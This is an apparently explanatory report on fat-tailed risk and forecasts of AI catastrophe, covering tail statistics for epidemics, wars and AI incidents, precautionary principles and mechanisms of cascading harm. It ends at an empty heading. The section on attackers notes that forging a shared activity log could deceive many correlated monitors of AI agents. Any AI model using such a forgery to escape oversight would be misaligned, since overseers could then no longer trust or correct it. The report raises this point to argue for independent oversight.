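# Fat-tailed uncertainty and forecasts of AI catastrophe: how far to trust them and what policy they support

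## What makes a catastrophe hard to forecast

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by artificial intelligence that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, or a little over 800 million people. None has happened, but forecasters still estimate the chances of one because governments and companies have to decide now how much to spend on prevention and how far to restrict the technology.

The estimates differ a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026), a panel of experts gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and an ensemble of four leading AI models gave 6%. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) drew on 241 models' answers to a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Some prominent people give higher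 figures. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, though some who give such figures mean human extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over it. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

A government could compare such numbers with a limit. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many frameworks for governing risk treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally trigger mandatory safeguards. The experts' 2% is far below that limit, at about 0.4% per five years if the risk is spread evenly to 2050. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reported a much higher figure for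 the next decade alone, from a researcher at one of the leading AI companies. But 10% over ten years is only about 5% over five, so that figure might also fall below the limit. The limit takes no account of the size of the loss, so it could allow a one-in-twenty chance of extinction. It is also usable only if somebody knows the probability.

A catastrophe can be hard to forecast for three separate reasons, which people often conflate when arguing about AI forecasts. The harm may be fat-tailed, meaning that one extreme event can outweigh all the others combined. The probabilities may be unknown, which is called deep uncertainty. And the system that produces the harm may be unpredictable in principle, no matter how much data anyone collects.

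Any of these problems can occur without the others. In one game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The winnings are fat-tailed, but everyone knows the odds exactly. The weather on a given day next summer is unpredictable, but meteorologists have a good idea of the spread of summer temperatures, and no summer day is a hundred times hotter than another. A company launching an unfamiliar product may have no idea of its odds of success, but it can't lose more than it invested. AI could present all of these problems at once, and a remedy for one, such as better-trained forecasters, may do little for the others.

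### Fat tails and the terms that go with them

Body weight is thin-tailed. If the heaviest person on record, at about 635 kilograms, joined a thousand adults averaging 75 kilograms, that person would make up less than 1% of the total weight. Wealth is fat-tailed. If someone with $200 billion joined a thousand people with $100,000 each, that person would own 99.95% of the group's money. Nassim Taleb popularised this pair of examples in *The Black Swan* (2007). A sample of a few hundred people gives a good estimate of the whole population's average weight, but a poor estimate of its average wealth if the sample happens to contain no billionaire, and the sample alone doesn't show that the estimate is poor.

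The tail exponent, α, is a number for how fat the tail is. For large sizes x, the chance that a harm X exceeds x is roughly

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α),

where C is a constant that sets the scale. With an α of 2, doubling the size cuts the chance to a quarter. With an α of 1, it cuts the chance only to a half. The cut is the same at every doubling, which is the great difference from the bell curve. There, going from two standard deviations above the average to four (a standard deviation is the usual measure of spread) makes the event about 700 times rarer, and going from four to eight makes it about 50 billion times rarer again.

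A lower α means a fatter tail, and when α is 1 or below, a quantity without an upper limit has an infinite average. The coin game has an α of 1, and its average winnings are infinite because every possible length of the game adds exactly one dollar to them: a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8, and so on. Deaths can't exceed the world's population of about 8 billion, so their average is finite, but it can still depend almost entirely on a few of the largest events.

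Event probability is the chance that something crosses a defined threshold, and it can vary enormously with the threshold chosen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the expert panel that gave 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 also gave 62% for an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The higher threshold requires about sixteen million times as many deaths as the lower one, but the experts judged it only about thirty times less likely to be crossed. The comparison is inexact because financial damage alone can meet the lower threshold. Taken at face value, though, the forecasts imply that the experts believe in a very fat tail.

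Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Estimating it for an AI catastrophe requires knowing how severe the catastrophe would be as well as how likely it is. At a 2% probability, expected deaths would be about 16 million if a catastrophe always killed a tenth of humanity and about 160 million if it always killed everyone.

The remaining terms describe the thing that is harmed. It is fragile if harm grows faster than the size of the shock, so that a few large shocks do more damage than many small ones with the same total. A hospital with four hours of backup power can get through ten separate one-hour power cuts, but may lose patients in a single ten-hour cut. Ruin is an unrecoverable loss, such as extinction, and it becomes much more likely when the risk is repeated. Someone who runs a 1% risk of ruin every year has about a 37% chance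 of avoiding it for a century.

### Risk and uncertainty

All these definitions work only if there is a probability to use. The American economist Frank Knight asked when there is one in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

Some probabilities come from pure calculation, like the one-in-six chance of a face on a perfect die. Others come from counting past cases. Nobody can say which bottles in a champagne maker's cellar will burst, but a fairly constant share does, so the maker can treat the loss as a fixed cost, like labour or materials. Fire insurance turns losses into a fixed cost in the same way, by pooling many buildings. Knight contrasted these cases with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer estimates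 how the expansion will turn out and usually has some sense of how good that estimate is, but there are too few similar cases to calculate how often such estimates are right. The manufacturer's confidence can be written as a fraction, like a probability, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat it as an objective one.

The experts' 2% is an estimate of this kind, but it is not worthless, because Knight treats uniqueness as a matter of degree. Everything resembles something else to some extent, so anyone who accepts a loose enough standard of similarity can form a group of cases. Modern forecasters call such a group a reference class and take a base rate from it. They have to judge whether powerful AI belongs with earlier technologies, with encounters between unequal civilisations, or with nothing at all, because counting cases cannot settle that question.

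Knight also saw that one can count how often a single person's judgements about all sorts of events turn out to be right, instead of counting outcomes among similar events. Forecasting tournaments do much the same a century later, and people with unusually accurate records in them are known as superforecasters. But Knight tied such a record to a more or less defined field of prediction, and it is hard to say how much a good record of forecasting elections a year ahead should raise our trust in a forecast of humanity's fate by 2050.

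Deep uncertainty is the broader modern term. It covers cases where people cannot agree on the probabilities or justify them, and worse cases where they cannot list the possible outcomes.

Calling the uncertainty about an AI catastrophe "Knightian", or unmeasurable, does not by itself show that a government should act differently than it would under measurable risk. Knight argued that for a decision taken entirely on its own, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty can be measured, because the person turns an opinion into odds and acts on them. The distinction begins to matter when someone can pool many cases, since pooling removes measurable risk. Knight found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any single case as absolutely isolated, except when that person's whole fortune or life was at stake. An AI catastrophe looks very much like that exception, because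 humanity cannot spread the loss over a pool of similar cases.

### Systems that defeat prediction

A forecaster with excellent data and an accurate model can still fail, because in some systems small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If errors in measuring the atmosphere doubled every two days, for example, measuring it a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about twenty days.

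Beyond that horizon, meteorologists rely on frequencies. Nobody can predict the date of a hurricane three years ahead, but insurers can use a rough estimate of how many arrive in a decade. This method requires a system that stays much the same for long enough to count events. AI may not meet that requirement, because developers replace their models within months and, unlike hurricanes, the people who build, use and regulate those models react to forecasts.

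### From cotton prices to AI

The study of tails and the study of unknown odds developed largely separately. In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier modelled changes in market prices as independent draws from a bell curve. Mandelbrot (1963), in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, argued that real price changes include far too many outliers to fit this model. For daily cotton prices, the average squared change, a standard measure of variation, did not seem to settle on any value as the series grew longer, even though the sample was enormous by the standards of economics. Mandelbrot had been studying incomes, whose upper tail follows a Pareto law, and proposed a family of distributions with the same sort of tail for prices. Mandelbrot (2001) reported that this model, in which the tail exponent α is below 2, had worked for cotton, some other commodities, some securities and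 some interest rates. When α is below 2, the theoretical variance is infinite, so the variance computed from a sample does not converge as the sample grows.

Taleb's *The Black Swan* brought the two lines of thought together for a wide public. A black swan is an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and looks explainable once it has happened. Whether an event counts depends on the observer, since the day of slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. Knight had allowed for such events in a passing remark about occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgement. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman applied the argument to climate policy, claiming that a fat-tailed chance of extreme warming could overwhelm an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. William Nordhaus disputed how far that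 result reached. Several writers later called COVID-19 a black swan, but Taleb insisted that it was a white one because a global pandemic was bound to come at some point. The dispute over AI raises the same problems with less data, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, whereas Mandelbrot had a long run of cotton prices to study.

### Two precautionary principles, and two conclusions

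The precautionary principle is an old answer to threats that governments cannot measure, but the name covers rules of very different strength. The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. The rule demands little else. A government that follows it could still reject a system for reporting AI incidents because it was too expensive, but not merely because experts disagree about the 2% estimate.

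The strong form shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity, who must show that it is safe before going ahead. A company would have to show that a new AI model is safe, and doubt would count against the company. Neither form fully removes the forecasting problem. Calling a measure cost-effective requires putting a value on the harm it prevents, and calling a model safe requires deciding how small a chance of disaster is small enough.

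People draw opposite conclusions about AI from the same uncertainty. Some think it strengthens the case for precaution. They argue that if nobody can say how bad the harm could get, nobody can rule out ruin, and that if a 2% estimate of the risk is shaky, the real figure could be much higher. Because underestimating the risk would be a permanent mistake, they conclude that those who want to build the most powerful systems should reduce the uncertainty first, and that society should hold back until they do.

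Others think this uncertainty undermines the case for restricting AI. They argue that unfounded estimates cannot justify measures with real and immediate drawbacks, and that because someone can imagine a disaster from almost any invention, the same reasoning would have stopped many useful ones. Restrictions also have uncertain and possibly severe consequences, such as delaying medicines or concentrating power in the hands of whoever enforces the rules. In their view, the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI, and a forecast that nobody can check does not meet it.

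## Testing whether a kind of harm is fat-tailed

People on both sides of this argument often assume that harm from AI would be fat-tailed. That is a factual claim, and statisticians have standard ways of testing it, but the tests need a long list of past events and the size of each one. No such list exists for AI catastrophes, so it helps to see first how the tests perform on epidemics, which have killed huge numbers of people over thousands of years.

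*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths each, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the mean was 4.9 million, about 64 times the median. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the influenza of 1918 account for almost three quarters of the deaths on the list.

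### Five tests on 72 epidemics

The quickest test is a log-log survival plot. For each death toll, it shows the share of epidemics that were at least that deadly, with both axes in powers of ten. A power law, the kind of tail that α describes, appears as a straight line with a slope of −α, while a thin tail curves downward more and more steeply.

The epidemics lie close enough to a straight line to suggest a fat tail, but many kinds of widely spread data look fairly straight on such axes. The list has 35 epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths, 18 with at least a million, six with at least 10 million and one with at least 100 million. If the line were straight, the same share of epidemics would remain after each tenfold increase in deaths. The shares are about a half, a third and a sixth, so the line bends downwards. The bend could be due to chance, since the last share is one epidemic out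 of six. Cirillo and Taleb treat a straight line as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a fat tail.

The maximum-to-sum ratio measures how much a single event dominates the total. With epidemics listed by date, it is the largest death toll so far divided by the total so far, recalculated at each epidemic. If the underlying average is finite, the ratio must eventually shrink to zero. For the weights of 72 adults, it would be about 2%. For epidemics, it was 88% after the Plague of Justinian, 65% after the Black Death and 39% at the end of the list. Cirillo and Taleb took this as a hint that the average is infinite. But the theorem sets no limit on how long the ratio takes to fall, and 72 events may be far too few.

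The mean excess plot shows the average amount by which events above a given threshold exceed it. For human lifespans, this average falls as the threshold rises, since a 90-year-old can expect fewer further years than a 60-year-old. With a fat tail it rises, and for a power law with a finite average it rises in a straight line. The 21 epidemics with more than 500,000 deaths exceeded that threshold by 16 million on average, and the eight with more than 5 million deaths exceeded that threshold by 36 million. The top end of the plot is unreliable because so few events remain there (only the Black Death passed 100 million deaths), so Cirillo and Taleb left out the last three points. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same data and raised a deeper objection. If α is below 1, as Cirillo and Taleb believe, the true mean excess is infinite at every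 threshold, so there is no finite value for the plot to estimate.

The Hill estimator measures how fat a tail is. It divides each death toll above a chosen threshold by that threshold, then averages the natural logarithms of the results. This average estimates ξ (xi), which equals 1/α. A larger ξ means a fatter tail, and if ξ is 1 or above, the mean death toll is infinite. The eight epidemics above 5 million deaths give a ξ of about 1.6.

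That figure depends heavily on the threshold. Corral found an α of 0.34 with a threshold of about 33,000 deaths and 0.45 with one of about 360,000, and α rose above 1 at the highest thresholds. If the death tolls followed a true power law, α should be roughly the same at every threshold. The estimator also cannot show that a tail isn't fat, because every death toll above the threshold has a positive logarithm and the average of those logarithms is therefore always positive. Even the heights of tall people, which are not fat-tailed, would give a positive ξ, although a very small one.

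The generalised Pareto distribution avoids this bias, because its ξ can be positive, zero or negative. The reason for using it comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values of a quantity. For a wide class of quantities, the amounts by which events exceed a threshold u come closer to this one family of curves as u rises. The chance that an event past the threshold exceeds it by more than y is

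P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale. Cirillo and Taleb chose a threshold of 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics, and estimated ξ at 1.62 and β at about 1.17 million. The curve matches the record well. It gives an epidemic past the threshold a 4.8% chance of going on to kill 100 million people, and one of the 25 did. The threshold is a compromise, because a lower one lets in small epidemics that may follow a different pattern and a higher one leaves too few to fit.

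Twenty-five events is also a small sample. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so a simple 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. The average is finite if ξ is below 1, and the interval includes such values, so the data don't show that the average is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data could point to a finite average, but they argue that the variance would still be infinite, which would make sample averages unreliable. Infinite variance requires a ξ of at least 0.5, so the interval narrowly supports them.

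They also altered every death toll at random by up to 20%, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that ξ always stayed above 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.10. That standard deviation reflects only how much historians' miscounts matter for the epidemics that happened to occur. The standard error of 0.52 is the better guide to how much ξ might have differed if history had produced a different list of epidemics.

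### The ceiling on deaths

The size of the world's population keeps the true average death toll finite, but the fitted curve has no such limit. It implies that an epidemic that kills more than 200,000 people has about a 0.3% chance of killing more than 7.7 billion, the world's population in 2020. This can't be corrected from the data, because no recorded epidemic has come near that limit. Even the Black Death killed about 137.5 million people, less than 2% of it.

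Cirillo and Taleb deal with the ceiling by stretching the scale before they fit the curve. They replace each death toll Y with

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where H is the world's population and L is the smallest toll they consider. Ordinary values barely move: the Black Death goes from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. Half of humanity becomes about 5.3 billion, 99% becomes about 35 billion, and everyone becomes infinity. The stretched quantity has no ceiling, so they can fit the generalised Pareto to it, convert the fitted curve back into real deaths and take the average. They call this the shadow mean. It allows for epidemics larger than any on record, which a sample average leaves out.

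For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million, against a sample average of 13.9 million. The direction of the correction is more trustworthy than its size. Putting their ξ and β for these epidemics into the same formula gives about 57 million, so the reported figure may be too low. Another ξ from within the interval would change the estimate again.

### A thinner tail that fits as well

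Corral fitted the same 72 epidemics with a lognormal, a distribution in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. A lognormal eventually falls faster than any power law, so its average is finite even without a ceiling on the death toll. The lognormal fitted all 72 epidemics, from 1,000 deaths upwards, whereas the power law fitted only the 43 with more than about 33,000 deaths.

Corral then generated artificial epidemics from the lognormal, in samples of 72, and ran the tests on them. The mean excess rose, the maximum-to-sum ratio stayed well above zero, and the estimated α drifted upwards with the threshold, as in the real record. These tests therefore can't distinguish a lognormal from a power law in a sample this small. The power law did better in a formal comparison on the 21 largest epidemics, because the lognormal's extra parameter didn't improve the fit enough to justify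 including it. But the power law also did better in the same comparison on the largest events in the artificial samples, which were drawn from a lognormal. Corral accepts that there are theoretical reasons to expect a power law for contagion and disputes only that this record demonstrates one.

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "fat-tailed". Cirillo and Taleb call a tail fat only if it follows a power law at large enough values. Corral's lognormal doesn't meet that definition, but it is so wide that one epidemic in a list of 72 can still kill more people than the other 71 combined.

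The choice of curve has little effect on the estimated probability of a very deadly epidemic but a large effect on the expected death toll. Suppose an epidemic has already killed a million people. Corral's lognormal and Cirillo and Taleb's generalised Pareto both give it a chance of about 7.5% of passing 100 million deaths. For 800 million, about a tenth of humanity, the lognormal gives about 1.5% and the generalised Pareto about 2%. But Corral put the expected death toll at 109 million under the lognormal and at infinity under a power law with an α below 1 and no ceiling. The 18 epidemics that did reach a million deaths averaged only about 20 million, so a planner who relied on that average would greatly underestimate the expected toll even under the thinner-tailed lognormal.

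The quality of the list limits both analyses. It has only one epidemic, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485, and 11 since 2008. Corral easily found ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths that were missing from it. Cirillo and Taleb had tried removing up to seven epidemics at random, but that can't correct for historians being more likely to record some epidemics than others.

A larger dataset supports a fat tail for the intensity of epidemics, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population, rather than for total deaths. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had a known duration and death toll. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments changed how epidemics end, and they chose intensity partly because it has no fixed ceiling. A generalised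 Pareto distribution fitted the intensities well over almost four orders of magnitude, with a ξ of 1.40, or an α of 0.71 far out in the tail. This α doesn't translate directly into one for total deaths, because a slow epidemic has a lower intensity than a fast one with the same toll.

Marani and colleagues also found that the yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold over the centuries, although the shape of the tail seemed constant. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was a once-in-91-years event when it struck and is a once-in-400-years event now. A forecast therefore needs the rate of epidemics as well as the tail exponent α. Someone with exactly the right α could still be wrong about the yearly risk by a factor of four.

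### Wars and the "long peace"

Researchers have used the same methods in a dispute over whether the decades since 1945 are a "long peace", in which wars have become rarer and less deadly. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years and found a ξ of about 1.5. With 331 conflicts above their threshold, the standard error was 0.12, so this tail is much better established than the one for epidemics. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Several decades without such a conflict are therefore not evidence either way about whether the danger has fallen.

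Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, reached a similar conclusion from 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. The paper's exponent of 1.53 describes the probability density, which falls one power faster than the chance of exceeding a given size, so α as used here is 0.53. Comparing published exponents requires checking which of the two is meant, since the same symbol can stand for either. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1945. The long peace would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically significant.

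*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) did find a real decline in the size of wars, but only after dividing battle deaths by the world's population. Clauset objects that the population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. Supporters of the adjustment can answer that it measures an individual's risk, which is what most people care about. Clauset's result rules out a dramatic change since 1945 but not a modest one.

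### What AI incident records can show

AI has a far shorter record than war or disease, and most of the work on it counts incidents without measuring their size, which a test for a fat tail requires. According to the Stanford AI Index figures in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), recorded incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) comes a little closer to measuring severity. It reports that 29 of 72 reliability failures involved deaths or injuries, but a yes-or-no label can't show whether one failure killed a hundred times as many people as another.

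The most direct analysis of severity is *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), which uses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5. These counts resemble the start of a fat tail but can't establish one because, as Giudici and colleagues stress, the ratings are ranks. A 5 might stand for ten times the loss of a 1 or for a million times, and none of the tests above can be applied without knowing which. The top rating also has no upper limit, so a large fraud and the collapse of a banking system would both be rated 5.

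*RiskNet* (2026) grouped news reports by the AI incident they covered and found a power law in the number of reports per incident, with a scaling exponent of about 2.53. Almost 30% of incidents had a single report, while a few had very many. This power law describes publicity, which is a poor stand-in for harm because an embarrassing chatbot can attract more news coverage than a fatal error in a hospital.

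Insurers have the strongest reason to measure losses in money. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report whose lead author works for an AI insurer, see "signs of thickening tails". In 2022 the typical story was an airline's chatbot inventing a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false claims in Google's AI search results, which the company alleged had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. This trend is worrying but weak evidence about the tail, because the largest loss on record can only rise as incidents accumulate. If α stayed at 1, doubling the number of incidents would roughly double the typical size of the largest one. Trout and colleagues also estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they consider the data too noisy, and the period too short, for strong conclusions.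 They say only that losses could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control the extreme risks.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Incident Database relies on media reports, which miss many minor events and favour prominent ones. This bias can make a kind of harm look more fat-tailed than it is. Self-driving cars are the exception, because California requires companies to report collisions and the miles their cars have driven. But a single car can kill only a few people, so the best data on AI incidents cover a kind of harm whose worst case is unusually small.

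Better records would help in estimating ordinary losses but would help little with catastrophe, because a short record would probably show only small losses whether the tail is fat or thin. An outcome that follows one incident in 10,000 has an 86% chance of being absent from a list of 1,498 incidents. If that outcome did a million times as much harm as a typical incident, it would still contribute, on average, about a hundred times as much harm as all the typical incidents together.

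A short record of epidemics can be misleading. Cirillo and Taleb list 11 epidemics since 2008, which killed about 49,000 people on average, a hundredth of the average for their full list. One was COVID-19, which they entered at 133,500 deaths in April 2020. By the time Marani and colleagues wrote the following year, it had killed more than 3.5 million. Someone who relied only on the recent data in April 2020 would have been reassured, and COVID-19's rising death toll would soon have proved them wrong.

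Extreme value theory can extrapolate from moderately large events to very large ones only if the same process produces both, and AI changes too fast for anyone to assume that. A database of wrongful arrests, deepfake frauds and car crashes may contain no events from the process that would cause a catastrophe. If so, even a perfect estimate of the tail exponent for those events could not be used to calculate how likely a catastrophe is.

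That leaves analogies and models. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that there are no suitable loss data for estimating how likely extreme AI losses are to occur together, and recommends using cloud outages and software supply chain failures as analogies. This brings back the reference class problem, since cloud outages, epidemics and wars could each suggest a different exponent. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, instead derives the tail from a model in which random fluctuations push a system past a critical threshold, so the result is only as believable as that mechanism.

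## How AI could produce extreme and unpredictable harm

Even without a usable record of past losses, people can ask how a loss would happen. In some processes the total harm stays close to its average however many things go wrong, while in others one small fault occasionally causes a loss thousands of times the usual size.

### How small shocks become large ones

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious software failure this year, and no failure affects any other. About ten companies will have a failure. The chance of more than 30 failures is less than one in ten million, because so many unrelated failures would have to happen in the same year.

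Now suppose the companies all depend on one supplier, which has a 1% chance each year of shipping a disastrous bug. The average is still ten failures a year, but now all 1,000 companies fail together in about one year in 100, and none fail in the other years. Something similar happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

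Harm can also multiply. Imagine a fault that passes through ten stages, each equally likely to double or halve the damage. The median outcome leaves the damage unchanged, but the average is about nine times the original damage and the worst case is 1,024 times. About the worst 5% of cases account for roughly two thirds of all the damage. If each stage instead added either two units of damage or half a unit, the worst case would be only 60% above the average. Multiplying many independent factors produces roughly a lognormal distribution, which Corral fitted to epidemics.

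Exponential growth that stops at a random moment produces a power-law distribution of final sizes. Suppose malicious software doubles the number of computers it controls every hour, and defenders have a 75% chance of stopping it in each hour. The chance of it reaching a given size then falls to a quarter each time that size doubles, so the tail exponent α is 2. If the software doubles every half hour instead and the defenders get no faster, they have only a 50% chance of stopping it before each doubling, and α falls to 1. A modest change in speed can therefore make the tail much fatter, which matters here because AI could speed up both attack and defence.

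Contagion between linked parts works in much the same way. Let R be the average number of further parts that each failed part brings down. When R is below 1, the average cascade involves

1 / (1 − R)

parts, which is 2 parts when R is 0.5 and 100 parts when R is 0.99. At exactly 1, the sizes of cascades follow a power law with an α of 0.5, up to the size of the system. Above 1, a single failure has some chance of spreading through most of the system.

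A system close to this threshold can look safe for a long time. If R is 0.99 and failures spread at random, about half of all cascades stop after one or two parts fail, even though the average is 100. Someone who had watched a dozen cascades might conclude that failures hardly spread.

### Fragility as a curve

These mechanisms determine how large a shock gets. The damage also depends on how the thing that receives the shock responds. In the first section, fragility meant harm that grows faster than the size of the shock. A simple formula in Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, makes this measurable by comparing uneven exposure with even exposure. If h(x) is the harm from an exposure of size x, and λ is the size of the swings around it, the cost of unevenness is

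[h(x + λ) + h(x − λ)] / 2 − h(x).

The thing is fragile over that range if the result is positive, meaning that the harm curve bends upwards, or is convex. Suppose harm is the square of exposure. A steady exposure of 10 does 100 units of harm each time. Alternating between 0 and 20 keeps the average exposure at 10 but does 0 and then 400 units of harm, an average of 200, which is twice as much.

In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, Taleb and Douady (2012) define fragility more generally, as how much the expected loss beyond a chosen breaking point rises when shocks become more spread out. They prove that a response curve of this kind creates such fragility, though their curves bend downwards because they count harm as a negative payoff. They also argue that anything that has survived for long must respond this way. The Earth has about 8,000 tiny earthquakes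 a day, and if damage were proportional to the shaking, the accumulated damage would already have made buildings collapse.

This definition is practical because people can use it without knowing the probabilities. An inspector can double the stress and see whether the harm more than doubles. For example, a hospital that uses AI to schedule its staff could switch the software off for one hour, then for two, and compare the disruption. But the test covers only the range of stress that someone is willing to try, so it would miss a threshold just beyond that range.

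Fragility can make a tail fatter. If shocks have an α of 2 and harm is the square of the shock, harm has an α of 1. But fragility doesn't turn a thin tail into a power law, and squaring a bell curve still gives a fairly thin tail. Taleb and West add that when harm levels off at a maximum, it has a thinner tail than the shock.

### Accidents nobody intended

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, describes how such failures arise in real organisations. The book grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which began when the main pumps feeding the cooling system stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then stuck open, while a control-room light indicated that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency supply, and about half the core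 melted. Each fault was ordinary, but together they created a situation the operators didn't understand in time.

Perrow thought two properties made such accidents unavoidable in the long run. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that people have no time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle there rarely becomes a disaster, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear plants have both properties, which are hard to manage together because complex systems need local staff who are free to improvise, and tightly coupled systems need central control and instant obedience. Extra safety devices can increase the danger by adding more parts that interact.

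Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent, so his theory gives no probability for them. Critics have pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have very good safety records.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies the theory to AI and warns that feedback loops and cascades could turn a minor disruption into a collapse. But Chin doesn't think every AI catastrophe would happen this way. Someone who used AI to help make a biological weapon would follow a fairly direct path from capability to harm. The harm would still have a fat tail because of the disease, even if AI didn't add one.

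### Perrier's threshold model

Perrier's attempt to derive a fat tail for AI from a threshold, mentioned in the last section, is short enough to check by hand. Perrier describes an AI system with a single number, such as its degree of misalignment. A second number, the control parameter, moves at random and could stand for computing power or the intensity of attacks. (Perrier calls it α, but this report uses *a* to avoid confusion with the tail exponent, which is unrelated.) While *a* is below a critical value *c*, the system stays near a safe state and the loss is zero. Above *c*, the safe state disappears, the system jumps to a distant one, and the loss depends on the length of the jump. Mathematicians call such a sudden change in a system's possible states a bifurcation.

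Whether the losses are heavy-tailed depends on an assumption about the jump. Perrier's main proof assumes that the jump's length grows without limit as *a* approaches *c* from above. If the length is proportional to 1/(*a* − *c*), and the loss is proportional to the length, then the losses have an α of 1, even if *a* follows a bell curve. But this oddly implies that a system barely past the threshold does more damage than one far beyond it.

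In the working example, a standard form called a fold, the length of the jump instead grows with the square root of *a* − *c*. If the loss is the square of that length, it is proportional to *a* − *c*, so its tail is as fat as the tail of *a*. If *a* follows a bell curve, the loss has a thin tail. The threshold determines whether there is any loss, but it doesn't make the tail fat.

In both versions, then, the fat tail comes from an assumption Perrier made at the start. Perrier calls the model a toy, uses no data, and leaves open what the control parameter would be in a real system. The model would be useful if researchers could find and measure such a parameter, because keeping it well below the threshold would limit the risk.

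### Attackers and the missing disasters

Attackers choose their targets, unlike accidents and random fluctuations. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two Federal Reserve economists in a personal capacity, examines what happens when many financial firms use AI agents and most of those agents run on the same model. AI agents are models that take actions such as trading or moving money.

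They argue that the record of cyber incidents is misleading because most attackers want money. A shared model is likely to be well defended, and breaking into it would invite retaliation, so a thief does better by attacking many weakly protected firms. Attacking the model becomes more profitable as more firms adopt it. If an attack earned $10,000 per firm and cost $5 million regardless of the number of firms, it would break even at 500 firms. A state that wanted disruption might not care about the cost. The record therefore consists largely of crimes that the financial system absorbed, and collecting more of them would not show how often the rare, destructive kind of attacker will strike.

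This is a stronger objection to extrapolating from incident data than the shortage of data, because it would apply even to a very long record. But it also makes the theory hard to refute. We would expect a history without systemic attacks if such attacks happen only once there is a large enough target, but also if they are too difficult to carry out. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their numbers are illustrative and that estimating real ones remains the central open problem.

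Their point about shared errors is easier to apply. Suppose several monitors watch the same agent, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Averaging N monitors reduces the variance of the error to

r + (1 − r)/N

times that of a single monitor. With a correlation of 0.5, five monitors bring it down to 60% and a thousand bring it down to about 50%, where it stays. If all of them read the same activity log, an attacker who forges the log deceives them all. A company that reports having many layers of oversight should therefore also show that the layers fail for different reasons.

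### Three limits on prediction

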